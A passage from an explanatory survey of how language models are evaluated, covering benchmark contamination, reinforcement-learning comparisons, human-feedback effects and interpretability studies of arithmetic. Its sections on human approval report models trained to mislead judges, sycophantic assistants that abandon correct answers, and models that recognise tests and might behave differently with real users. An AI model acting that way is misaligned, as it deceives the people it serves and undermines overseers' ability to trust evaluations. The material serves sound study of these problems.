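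A revised test, MMMU-Pro, drops the questions that text-only models could answer. It also offers up to ten options instead of four, and in one version puts the question inside the picture. Scores fell by 17 to 27 points. Part of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. A model that can answer half the questions and guesses the rest would score 62.5% on average with four options and 55% with ten.

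Models can also do well without pictures on questions that seem to need them. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi and colleagues trained a small model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark with all the X-rays removed, and it ranked first on the benchmark. It must have learned patterns in how people wrote the questions. The researchers also found that leading models described pictures they had never received. These models scored higher when the researchers left out the pictures without saying so than when they told the models to guess without them.

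Altering the picture is a closer counterpart to Wu's changed rules. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues edited pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal. The models were perfectly accurate on the originals but counted correctly in only about 17% of the edited pictures. Most wrong answers gave the number in the original. The models could presumably have counted four stripes on a plain background, but what they had learned about the logo interfered.

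### Private and renewed tests

When an old test is altered, people can dispute whether the two versions are equally difficult, and a new test can leak into training data once it is public. Benchmark makers have therefore tried several ways to keep questions fresh.

Some benchmarks use invented material. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) has 80 programming tasks, of which 34 come from real changes to public projects, which a model may have seen. Another 24 use existing software that the designers rebuilt from scratch, and 22 use wholly artificial projects. The designers also discarded any task on which their own solution did not get full marks, a check that would have caught some of the faults in older benchmarks.

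Other tests use code that was never public. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system, all from private software that the company licensed from other businesses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%. But there are only ten tasks, so even with eight attempts at each, the margin of error is close to 30 points if a model tends to solve a given task either always or never. Outsiders also can't read the tasks, so they can't look for faulty tests.

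To test closed models, Zhang and colleagues had to send every GSM1k question to the companies that run them, which put the test's privacy at risk. They trusted the companies not to train on the questions, but held back a few other finished problems so that a later comparison could show whether the questions had leaked.

The third approach is to replace the benchmark regularly. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced a programming test that was only a few months old. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on the new one. This drop isn't evidence of leaks, because the company deliberately made the tasks larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code. SWE-2 fell much further, from 50.0% to 23.9%, and went from third to last among the six models compared. Its developers may have fitted it too closely to the older kind of task, or it may handle large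 changes badly.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks that major developers had used in their reports to find what makes a benchmark saturate, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. Nearly half were saturated, and older benchmarks were more likely to be. Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer than those written by crowd workers. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference.

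Keeping the questions secret is still useful despite that last result, because it makes a high score more believable, even if it doesn't make one less likely. A test also saturates when models get better at what it measures, and hiding the questions doesn't prevent that.

### Asking a model for everything it knows

Even new questions cover only what someone thought to ask, so they may miss much of what a model knows. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead gave models the name of a person, place or thing and asked for all the facts they knew about it, as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. Their benchmark, BeQu, has 10,000 such names, drawn at random from Wikipedia articles that passed checks for length and clarity.

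For each name, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Another language model then judged the statements in both directions:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{statements the documents support}}{\text{statements the model made}}$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{facts in the documents that the statements cover}}{\text{facts in the documents}}$$

If a model makes 40 statements and the documents support 34 of them, its precision is 85%. If the documents contain 110 facts and the statements cover 33 of them, its recall is 30%. A model that states only what it is sure of will have high precision and low recall, and a quiz with fixed questions can easily miss this difference.

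The researchers also tested the judge. It accepted 91.5% of statements taken from Wikipedia, but only 2.2% after the researchers replaced their objects with ones from statements about other subjects. On a small sample of ordinary cases, however, it agreed with human raters 80% of the time, so small differences between models may be due to the judge.

A true statement also counts against a model if the documents don't mention it. The researchers estimate that 20 documents contain about 41% of the information in 200, so this must happen quite often. A model with low recall may also know more than it lists, because it may have stopped at the number of facts the prompt suggests, which is 50 to 100 for a very popular subject and fewer for others.

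Giordano and Razniewski ran 20 models in September and October 2026. Commercial models gave the best results, but several open models did nearly as well. Requiring the models to use a standard set of relations made their statements more accurate but less complete. Results varied little between runs. Telling the models to produce more or fewer facts had surprisingly little effect on the trade-off between accuracy and completeness.

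The benchmark also includes 100 things that do not exist, such as an underground railway in Dresden. The right response for each is an empty list, which guards against a model that can write plausible facts about anything. A multiple-choice exam could not easily include the same safeguard, because every question has a right answer on the page.

BeQu has no short answer key to leak, but most models have trained on Wikipedia, so a model could do well by restating articles it has memorized. That is hardly cheating on a test of factual knowledge. But listing facts doesn't show that a model can use them to solve a problem, which is a separate ability, as the experiments with invented biographies showed.

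## Comparisons of models before and after human feedback

Even a carefully altered test of a finished model can't show which stage of training produced an ability. To find out, researchers need to compare the same model before and after post-training. If the earlier version could already solve a kind of problem, post-training only made the ability more reliable or easier to see. Most of these comparisons concern reinforcement learning on automatically marked tasks, because a program can mark thousands of attempts cheaply. Training on human approval raises a further problem because it can change how good an answer looks without changing whether it is right.

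### Measuring what a base model knows

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a direct question even if it has learned the answer. Testers can instead compare the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model might give "are" a probability of 12% and "is" 3%. The correct verb is then four times as likely, even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes just before it.

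*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared asking models direct questions with reading their probabilities, using six models. The models had to judge grammar, finish sentences from news articles published after their training, and choose between "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. A model's answers agreed less with its probabilities the less the question resembled plain text to continue. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a direct question does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. Worked examples, which they did not give the models, might have narrowed the gap. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) extends the point to small models, where the extra demands of a question can hide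 what the model knows.

Post-training can enable a model to express knowledge it already has. Lupyan reports that base models give ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities but seem unable to say which sentences are ungrammatical. In preliminary tests, they could do so after fine-tuning on a small set of ordinary instructions and answers that included no grammar judgements.

Probabilities are harder to interpret in a finished chat model. Post-training pushes them towards answers that raters or grading programs reward, so they no longer estimate how often a piece of text occurs. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training made it less so. In a well-calibrated model, answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. If a model normally reasons at length before answering, measuring its probabilities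 immediately after the question leaves out that reasoning. Companies also often withhold the probabilities. OpenAI removed access to them for one of its models two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted.

Testers often score base models on the probabilities they assign to possible answers, but score tuned models on the answers they write. Part of an apparent gain from post-training may therefore come from the change in scoring method, so a fair comparison needs the same tasks and scoring method for both.

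### One attempt or many

One fair comparison gives both versions many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a tester draws n attempts and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

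The result can depend heavily on k. Take a test with only two problems, and suppose that training makes a model much better at one and causes it to lose the other:

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same kind of crossover in real models. They compared open models of up to 32 billion weights with versions trained further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained versions solved more problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning on the first attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark,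 the starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model find solutions sooner but does not give it new ones. That fits the theory that reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of answers the starting model could already give. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole curve, so their test can detect new ability. On the only two problems they checked, they also found that the starting model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions.

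More attempts also give a model more chances to guess the right answer. Answers in AIME, the American competition that Yue and colleagues included, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 12% chance of finding the right answer within 128 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if the answer was right and another language model, with 8 billion weights, judged the reasoning sound. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

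They also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. The usual training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each one an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

An answer's advantage is (r − r̄)/σ, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of r in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that 20% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning, and that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time. In a large group, the average advantage is 1.46 for a sound solution and −0.36 for an unsound one. Training therefore favours sound reasoning, even though nobody grades the reasoning itself.

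Guessing explains only part of the crossover. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the school word problems that the models rarely got right. Of the 25 that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. They also found the crossover in programming, where a guess hardly ever passes all the tests.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. If having an ability means tending to succeed, a model that goes from one success in 200 attempts to nine in ten has gained one, even if it can't solve any problem that it never solved before. The higher success rate matters to users who can't check the answers, because they couldn't tell which of 200 solutions was the right one.

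### Problems that the starting model never solves

If every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Even if a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that short training runs narrow the range of problems a model can solve, but that longer runs can partly overcome this and may widen the range. The expected change in an answer's score is proportional to its current probability, so training first strengthens good answers that are already common. Once these are close to certain, their probability can rise little further, and a rare but better answer can become more likely when the model happens to sample it.

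The clearest example of a new skill comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). They adapted the puzzle game Manufactoria, in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for the solutions. A 4-billion-parameter model failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000.

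Ordinary training produced no improvement. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. Full solutions stayed under 1%, but there were now some for training to reward. After the researchers switched to rewarding only full solutions, performance barely changed for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved all the puzzles. It had never been shown a solution, although the partial credit gave it considerable guidance. In another set of tasks, trained models could handle harder and combined versions of their training tasks but did badly when a problem needed an unconventional approach.

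A more direct way to help is to show the model a few solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 points across five models. They then ran three rounds that each began with a teacher model writing solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. Two of the three benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, so a single problem changes the score on either exam by 3.3 points. The method is also partly distillation, because it uses a teacher's solutions, and Yue and colleagues had already credited distillation with adding new ability.

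Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled what a model had learned beforehand by inventing a kind of arithmetic with relabelled numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations to carry out. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to work forwards, backwards, or either way at random, and then trained them on longer problems with reinforcement learning.

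| Method taught | Before, on problems of 2–5 steps | After, on problems of 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backwards only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The copy that could use both methods learned which one suited each problem. The other two copies got better at the method they had but never learned the missing one. Reinforcement learning can evidently greatly improve accuracy just by teaching a model when to use the abilities it already has.

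Results from 2026 vary with the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that the 14-billion Qwen3 model's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for information. Some of their questions need one look-up after another, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. *AuXSpec* (2026) is about writing formal specifications of what a program must do.

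| Study and task | Attempts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Broke & Why*, Qwen3-14B | 64 | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| Zhai and colleagues, mathematics without search | 64 | 84% | 84% |
| Zhai and colleagues, chained look-ups | 64 | 77% | 81% |
| *AuXSpec*, program specifications | 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |

The first and third differences are weak evidence. The fall from 66.7% to 63.3% would correspond to solving 19 problems out of 30 instead of 20. In the chained look-ups, the trained model gained five questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time. Zhai and colleagues got a stronger result by training another copy on expert solutions to the same 200 problems. That copy solved only 73 of the 100 test questions. The copy trained with reinforcement learning could solve nine questions that the expert-trained copy could not, and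 failed on one that the expert-trained copy could solve.

In *AuXSpec*, 33 problems were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only before, a difference much too large to be chance. But the starting model had already been fine-tuned on examples, so this is not a comparison with a base model. The gap between the two models was also still shrinking, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256.

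### Better answers without more training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more likely, a different way of choosing answers might do the same for an untrained model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to pick whole solutions with probabilities proportional to

$$p(x)^{\alpha}$$

where p(x) is the probability the base model gives to solution x. They set α to 4, which greatly favours solutions that were already likely.

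Sharpening the probabilities of whole solutions differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three solutions with probabilities of 20% each. Lowering the temperature favours the second opening, because its total is 60%. Squaring the probabilities of whole solutions favours the first, because it gives 0.16 for the first opening and 3 × 0.04, or 0.12, for the second. The method therefore gives more weight to an opening with one likely continuation than to one with several less likely ones.

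| Method, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Lowering the temperature alone produces two-thirds of the gain on MATH500 that reinforcement learning does. The more elaborate method gets closer to the full gain but generates almost nine times as many tokens. Comparing a trained model with a base model sampled in the ordinary way will therefore overstate the effect of training, because a change of settings could have produced much of the gain.

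However, likely text is not always well reasoned. If a base model has memorised a published solution, that solution will be among its most probable outputs, and a method that favours probable outputs will find it.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on correct answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the Qwen model must already have been capable of the extra right answers.

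*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers contamination as the explanation. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards produced consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) adds evidence from individual MATH-500 questions. When random rewards turned a wrong answer into a right one, the model generally also became better at completing that question's text. The paper reports no such improvement on LiveMathBench and no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo models.

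Shao and colleagues proposed a different explanation based on clipping, a safety limit in the training method that stops a training step from raising a token's probability by more than a set proportion, say 20%. A token at 2% reaches the limit at 2.4%, but a token at 85% never reaches it, because 20% more would be over 100%. Random training updates could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen already tended to work through problems in the style of computer code, which often gave right answers.

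*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly makes a model more certain of its choices and conveys no useful information. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) holds that a model's existing ability at a task is what matters, and that a model can have this ability without contamination. It identifies logic puzzles that models solved well with no sign of contamination.

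*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, and the explanations can all be partly right. The evidence of contamination is strong for MATH-500 in particular. In any case, a gain on an old benchmark does not show that a model learned from its rewards. Researchers can check whether it did by training a second copy with random rewards and testing both copies on new problems.

### What human approval rewards

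A person's approval is some evidence that an answer is right, but it also reflects how convincing the answer sounds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained on human approval. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge the model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, they approved more of the model's answers, but hardly more of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

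The researchers also trained models with rewards for truly correct answers. Correctness then increased, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. Human approval, however, rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and many judges chose "unsure". Judges with more time or expertise would presumably have accepted fewer wrong answers, but developers use quick judgements because expert ones are expensive.

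In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers in more and less assertive styles, then compared the errors crowd workers reported with those found in a more careful check. Crowd workers noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive, which would make their remaining errors harder to spot.

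Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, examined five AI assistants in 2023 and found it in all of them. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often gave way. Claude 1.3, the worst case, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. In the data used to train reward models, matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so human feedback is not its only source.

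In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering responses higher, so developers who follow user ratings still have a reason to keep their models flattering.

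### Preference leaderboards

The best-known public ranking of models is based on this kind of approval. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The operators turn the votes into ratings R, which predict how often one model will beat another:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A model with a 70-point lead wins about 60% of votes. The requests are new and varied, so a model can't score well by memorising answers.

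*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises the ranking for letting a few companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would typically have been about 20 points too high. That error shrinks as the released version collects new votes, but the advantage lasts if the company has found a version that visitors really do prefer.

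The study also estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%. Training on such data raised performance on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same kind of requests, by up to 112% in relative terms.

The operators replied that any developer could test private versions, and that this helps developers learn what people prefer. They also objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so the 112% does not directly measure a change in the human ranking. That objection is fair, but it does not address the complaint about selective publication.

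Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, which reached second place on the leaderboard. The public version later ranked 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta had not interpreted their rules as they expected, and they changed the rules.

In 2024 the ranking site's operators began publishing rankings that adjust for the length and formatting of answers, and several models moved noticeably up or down. The site's ranking is reasonable evidence of which answers its visitors like, but much weaker evidence of correctness on questions they can't check.

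### Practice with the format of a test

Post-training also gives models practice with test formats. A model that knows a subject but has never had to pick A, B, C or D may score close to 25% on a multiple-choice exam. In 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt called such practice "training on the test task". It makes comparisons between models misleading, even though it involves no leaked questions and is not cheating.

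Suppose an older model scores 45% on a test and a newer one scores 58%. After both get the same training on similar questions, the older model leads 62% to 60%. The newer model's initial lead came from having already been trained on such questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran this experiment on more than fifty base models. Those released after November 2023 did better on MMLU and GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computation. This advantage largely disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same material for each task. Some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in large models also appeared in smaller ones after fine-tuning. The base models differed before fine-tuning because developers now include instructions and exam-like material in pretraining. In a 2025 follow-up, Hardt's group found that model rankings are much more similar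 across benchmarks when every model is first fine-tuned in this way.

Giving models the same extra training before testing them is a good way to compare what they can learn to do, but someone choosing a model to use as it comes needs to know how well it works without that training.

### When a test brings out too little

Weak elicitation understates a model's ability, and differences in practice are one case of this general problem. Karan and Du found that Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, solved 21.3% of HumanEval's programming problems with ordinary sampling and 73.2% with their method. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it solved only 13.4%. A tester who saw only the 21.3% or the 13.4% would have badly underestimated the model.

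A low score is better evidence that a model lacks an ability when testers have tried several prompts, provided suitable tools, allowed many attempts and fine-tuned the model on similar tasks. Testers who want to rule out a dangerous ability need to do all this and report how much effort they made.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, makes some results harder to interpret. Tests often look different from ordinary requests, and models have learned about many benchmarks from the web. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Recognising a test matters more when the test measures honesty or caution, because a model might behave differently with a real user, than when it measures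 a skill such as multiplication, where recognition does not help.

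## Evidence from inside the networks

Altered questions give only indirect evidence of whether a model stored an answer or worked it out. Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its computation directly.

As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, and neurons, which respond to particular patterns by adding to the numbers in the list. These internal numbers are called activations. Two models may both complete "36 + 59 =" with "95", even though the activations in one represent the last digits separately and the activations in the other only identify a familiar line. Activations are hard to interpret because nobody designed them, so they come without labels.

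### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. The model itself does not change. The simplest version, a linear probe, calculates

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b)$$

where h is the list of activations, A and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

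A probe's success can mislead in two ways. First, the probe, rather than the model, may have learned the task. If the activations identify the word "doctor", a probe can learn from its training examples that "doctor" is a noun, even if the model never distinguishes nouns from verbs. Second, the activations may contain information that the model doesn't use. If a sum appears in a French sentence, a probe could probably detect the language at the equals sign, although the answer doesn't depend on it.

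Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for probes that learn the task themselves. They gave every distinct word a random label from the same set of 45 labels that they used for parts of speech, so that "the" might always have label 17. A language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them word by word. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones is its selectivity. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

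| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

All three label parts of speech about equally well. But the large network could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

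*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task, with its random labels, is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74% on random labels, although other tests suggested that it was learning little by itself. The paper questions whether making the labels random keeps the information needed to predict them out of the activations. A word's identity determines its random label, so activations that identify the word already contain most of what the probe needs.

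Researchers still use control tasks, now adapted to the particular shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their shuffled controls.

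Even when a probe is highly selective, the model may not use the information the probe detects. Researchers have to change the activations to test whether it does.

### Interventions

In an intervention, researchers alter part of a model's activity and check whether its output changes as they predicted. Researchers did this when they edited the board position inside an Othello model. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used activation patching, a common form of intervention, on four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B.

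They gave the model "226 − 68 =", for which the answer is 158, and replaced the output of one component with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the component matters, 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. They scored the effect as

$$E=\frac12\left(\frac{P^*(r')-P(r')}{P(r')}+\frac{P(r)-P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right)$$

where r is the right answer, r′ is the other prompt's answer, and P and P* are the probabilities before and after the change. Suppose that a patch cuts the probability of 158 from 80% to 20% and raises that of 38 from 1% to 5%. The two terms are 4 and 3, so the effect is 3.5.

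Only a few attention heads mattered for the arithmetic. They copied information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network produced the answer. Consistent with this, a linear probe could read the answer accurately only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

The researchers then kept these components and replaced the output of everything else with its average over many arithmetic prompts. The kept components, called a circuit, preserved 96% of the model's performance. That figure measures the raw score of the correct token rather than accuracy, and it covers only problems the model already solved.

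Interventions can mislead too. An important component may look useless when switched off because others supply the same information. Patching can also create combinations of activity that ordinary text never produces, and the model's response to these may reveal little about how it normally works.

### Circuit tracing

Patching shows which parts of a network matter, but not what they compute. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that follows the steps from input to output. Researchers train a "replacement model" in which simpler components imitate the original model's neurons. These components consist of features, few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, which might be numbers ending in 6, for example. For a given prompt, the method draws a graph of which features contributed to which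 others and to the answer.

The graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original by a different route, so researchers check the graph by intervening on the original. The method also takes each attention head's pattern as given, so it cannot explain why the model attends to one word over another. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) and estimated that it gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

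### Two paths to 95

For one of those prompts, "36 + 59 =", Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used parallel paths. One path approximated the sum. Another handled the last digits. It used features that respond to a number ending in 6 combined with one ending in 9, and these features promote answers ending in 5.

The two paths determine the answer only in combination. If the rough path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the other path gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. The rough path can therefore be off by several units, and the other path has to handle only the 100 possible pairs of last digits.

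The same last-digit features were active in text that did not look like arithmetic, including a citation where the model had to predict the year of a journal volume. This is good evidence that the model does not simply recall "36 + 59 = 95", because a memorized sum would not help it predict the year.

*A geometric calculator*, by researchers at the company Goodfire, describes a more regular mechanism. The network they studied represents numbers as positions on circles, like hours on a clock, and adds separately on each circle. For 6 + 8, the circle with period 2 gives 0, and the circles with periods 5 and 10 both give 4. A sum of 4 would give the same three results as 14, so the network also needs information about size, which circles with longer periods can supply.

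### Many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues examined individual neurons and found something that looks much less like a method. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for most of the model's performance on each arithmetic operation. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the scores of answers that fit it. One activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

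Four invented rules of this kind show how such neurons could settle on 158:

| Candidate | 150 to 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | 140 to 160 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No single rule identifies the answer, but only 158 satisfies all of them. Nikankin and colleagues called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They sorted the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation by type of rule, and 91% fitted at least one type. A neuron fitted if the problems that activated it overlapped enough with those the rule should cover. The researchers chose the types after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this may have imposed human categories on the model.

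The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems those neurons should affect, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several relevant types at once lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from irrelevant types. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested. The rules do not seem to have replaced an earlier method or been replaced by a later one.

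### Whether the rules amount to addition

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. Their rejection of memorisation is easy to accept, because about half a million additions have both numbers and the result between 0 and 1,000, too many for 3,200 neurons to store one each.

The first half depends partly on the level of description. A neuron that promotes answers ending in 4 is a heuristic on its own, but it could also be part of Goodfire's system of circles or of the last-digit path in Claude. Describing a calculator one transistor at a time would also produce a long list of narrow rules. Nikankin and colleagues argue that earlier work on circular representations of numbers covers only part of the mechanism, since many of the neurons they found respond to ranges and other patterns.

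To judge whether a model that uses a collection of rules has learned to add, it helps to ask which numbers the rules cover. The school method of carrying works on numbers of any length, but a neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with twelve-digit numbers. Rules that cover all numbers below 1,000 support the claim that a model can add those numbers as well as the school method would. They support the claim that it can add in general only if something in the model can apply them repeatedly.

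Current models may do this in writing. The studies of Llama and Claude looked at answers the model gave immediately, in one pass through the network. A model that writes out its working can split a long sum into small ones and use its narrow rules on each. Llama 3 treats numbers up to 1,000 as single tokens, which makes the school method awkward. Nikankin and colleagues say a model with one token per digit might work differently.

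### Asking the model how it added

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The traced computation had no carrying step. This mismatch is probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but learned to do arithmetic by being trained to predict the right number.

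Training also gives a model only limited access to its own processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that models can report on some of their internal representations, but that much more processing happens automatically beneath these. If so, a model could answer sincerely, as far as that word applies, and still misdescribe the method it used.

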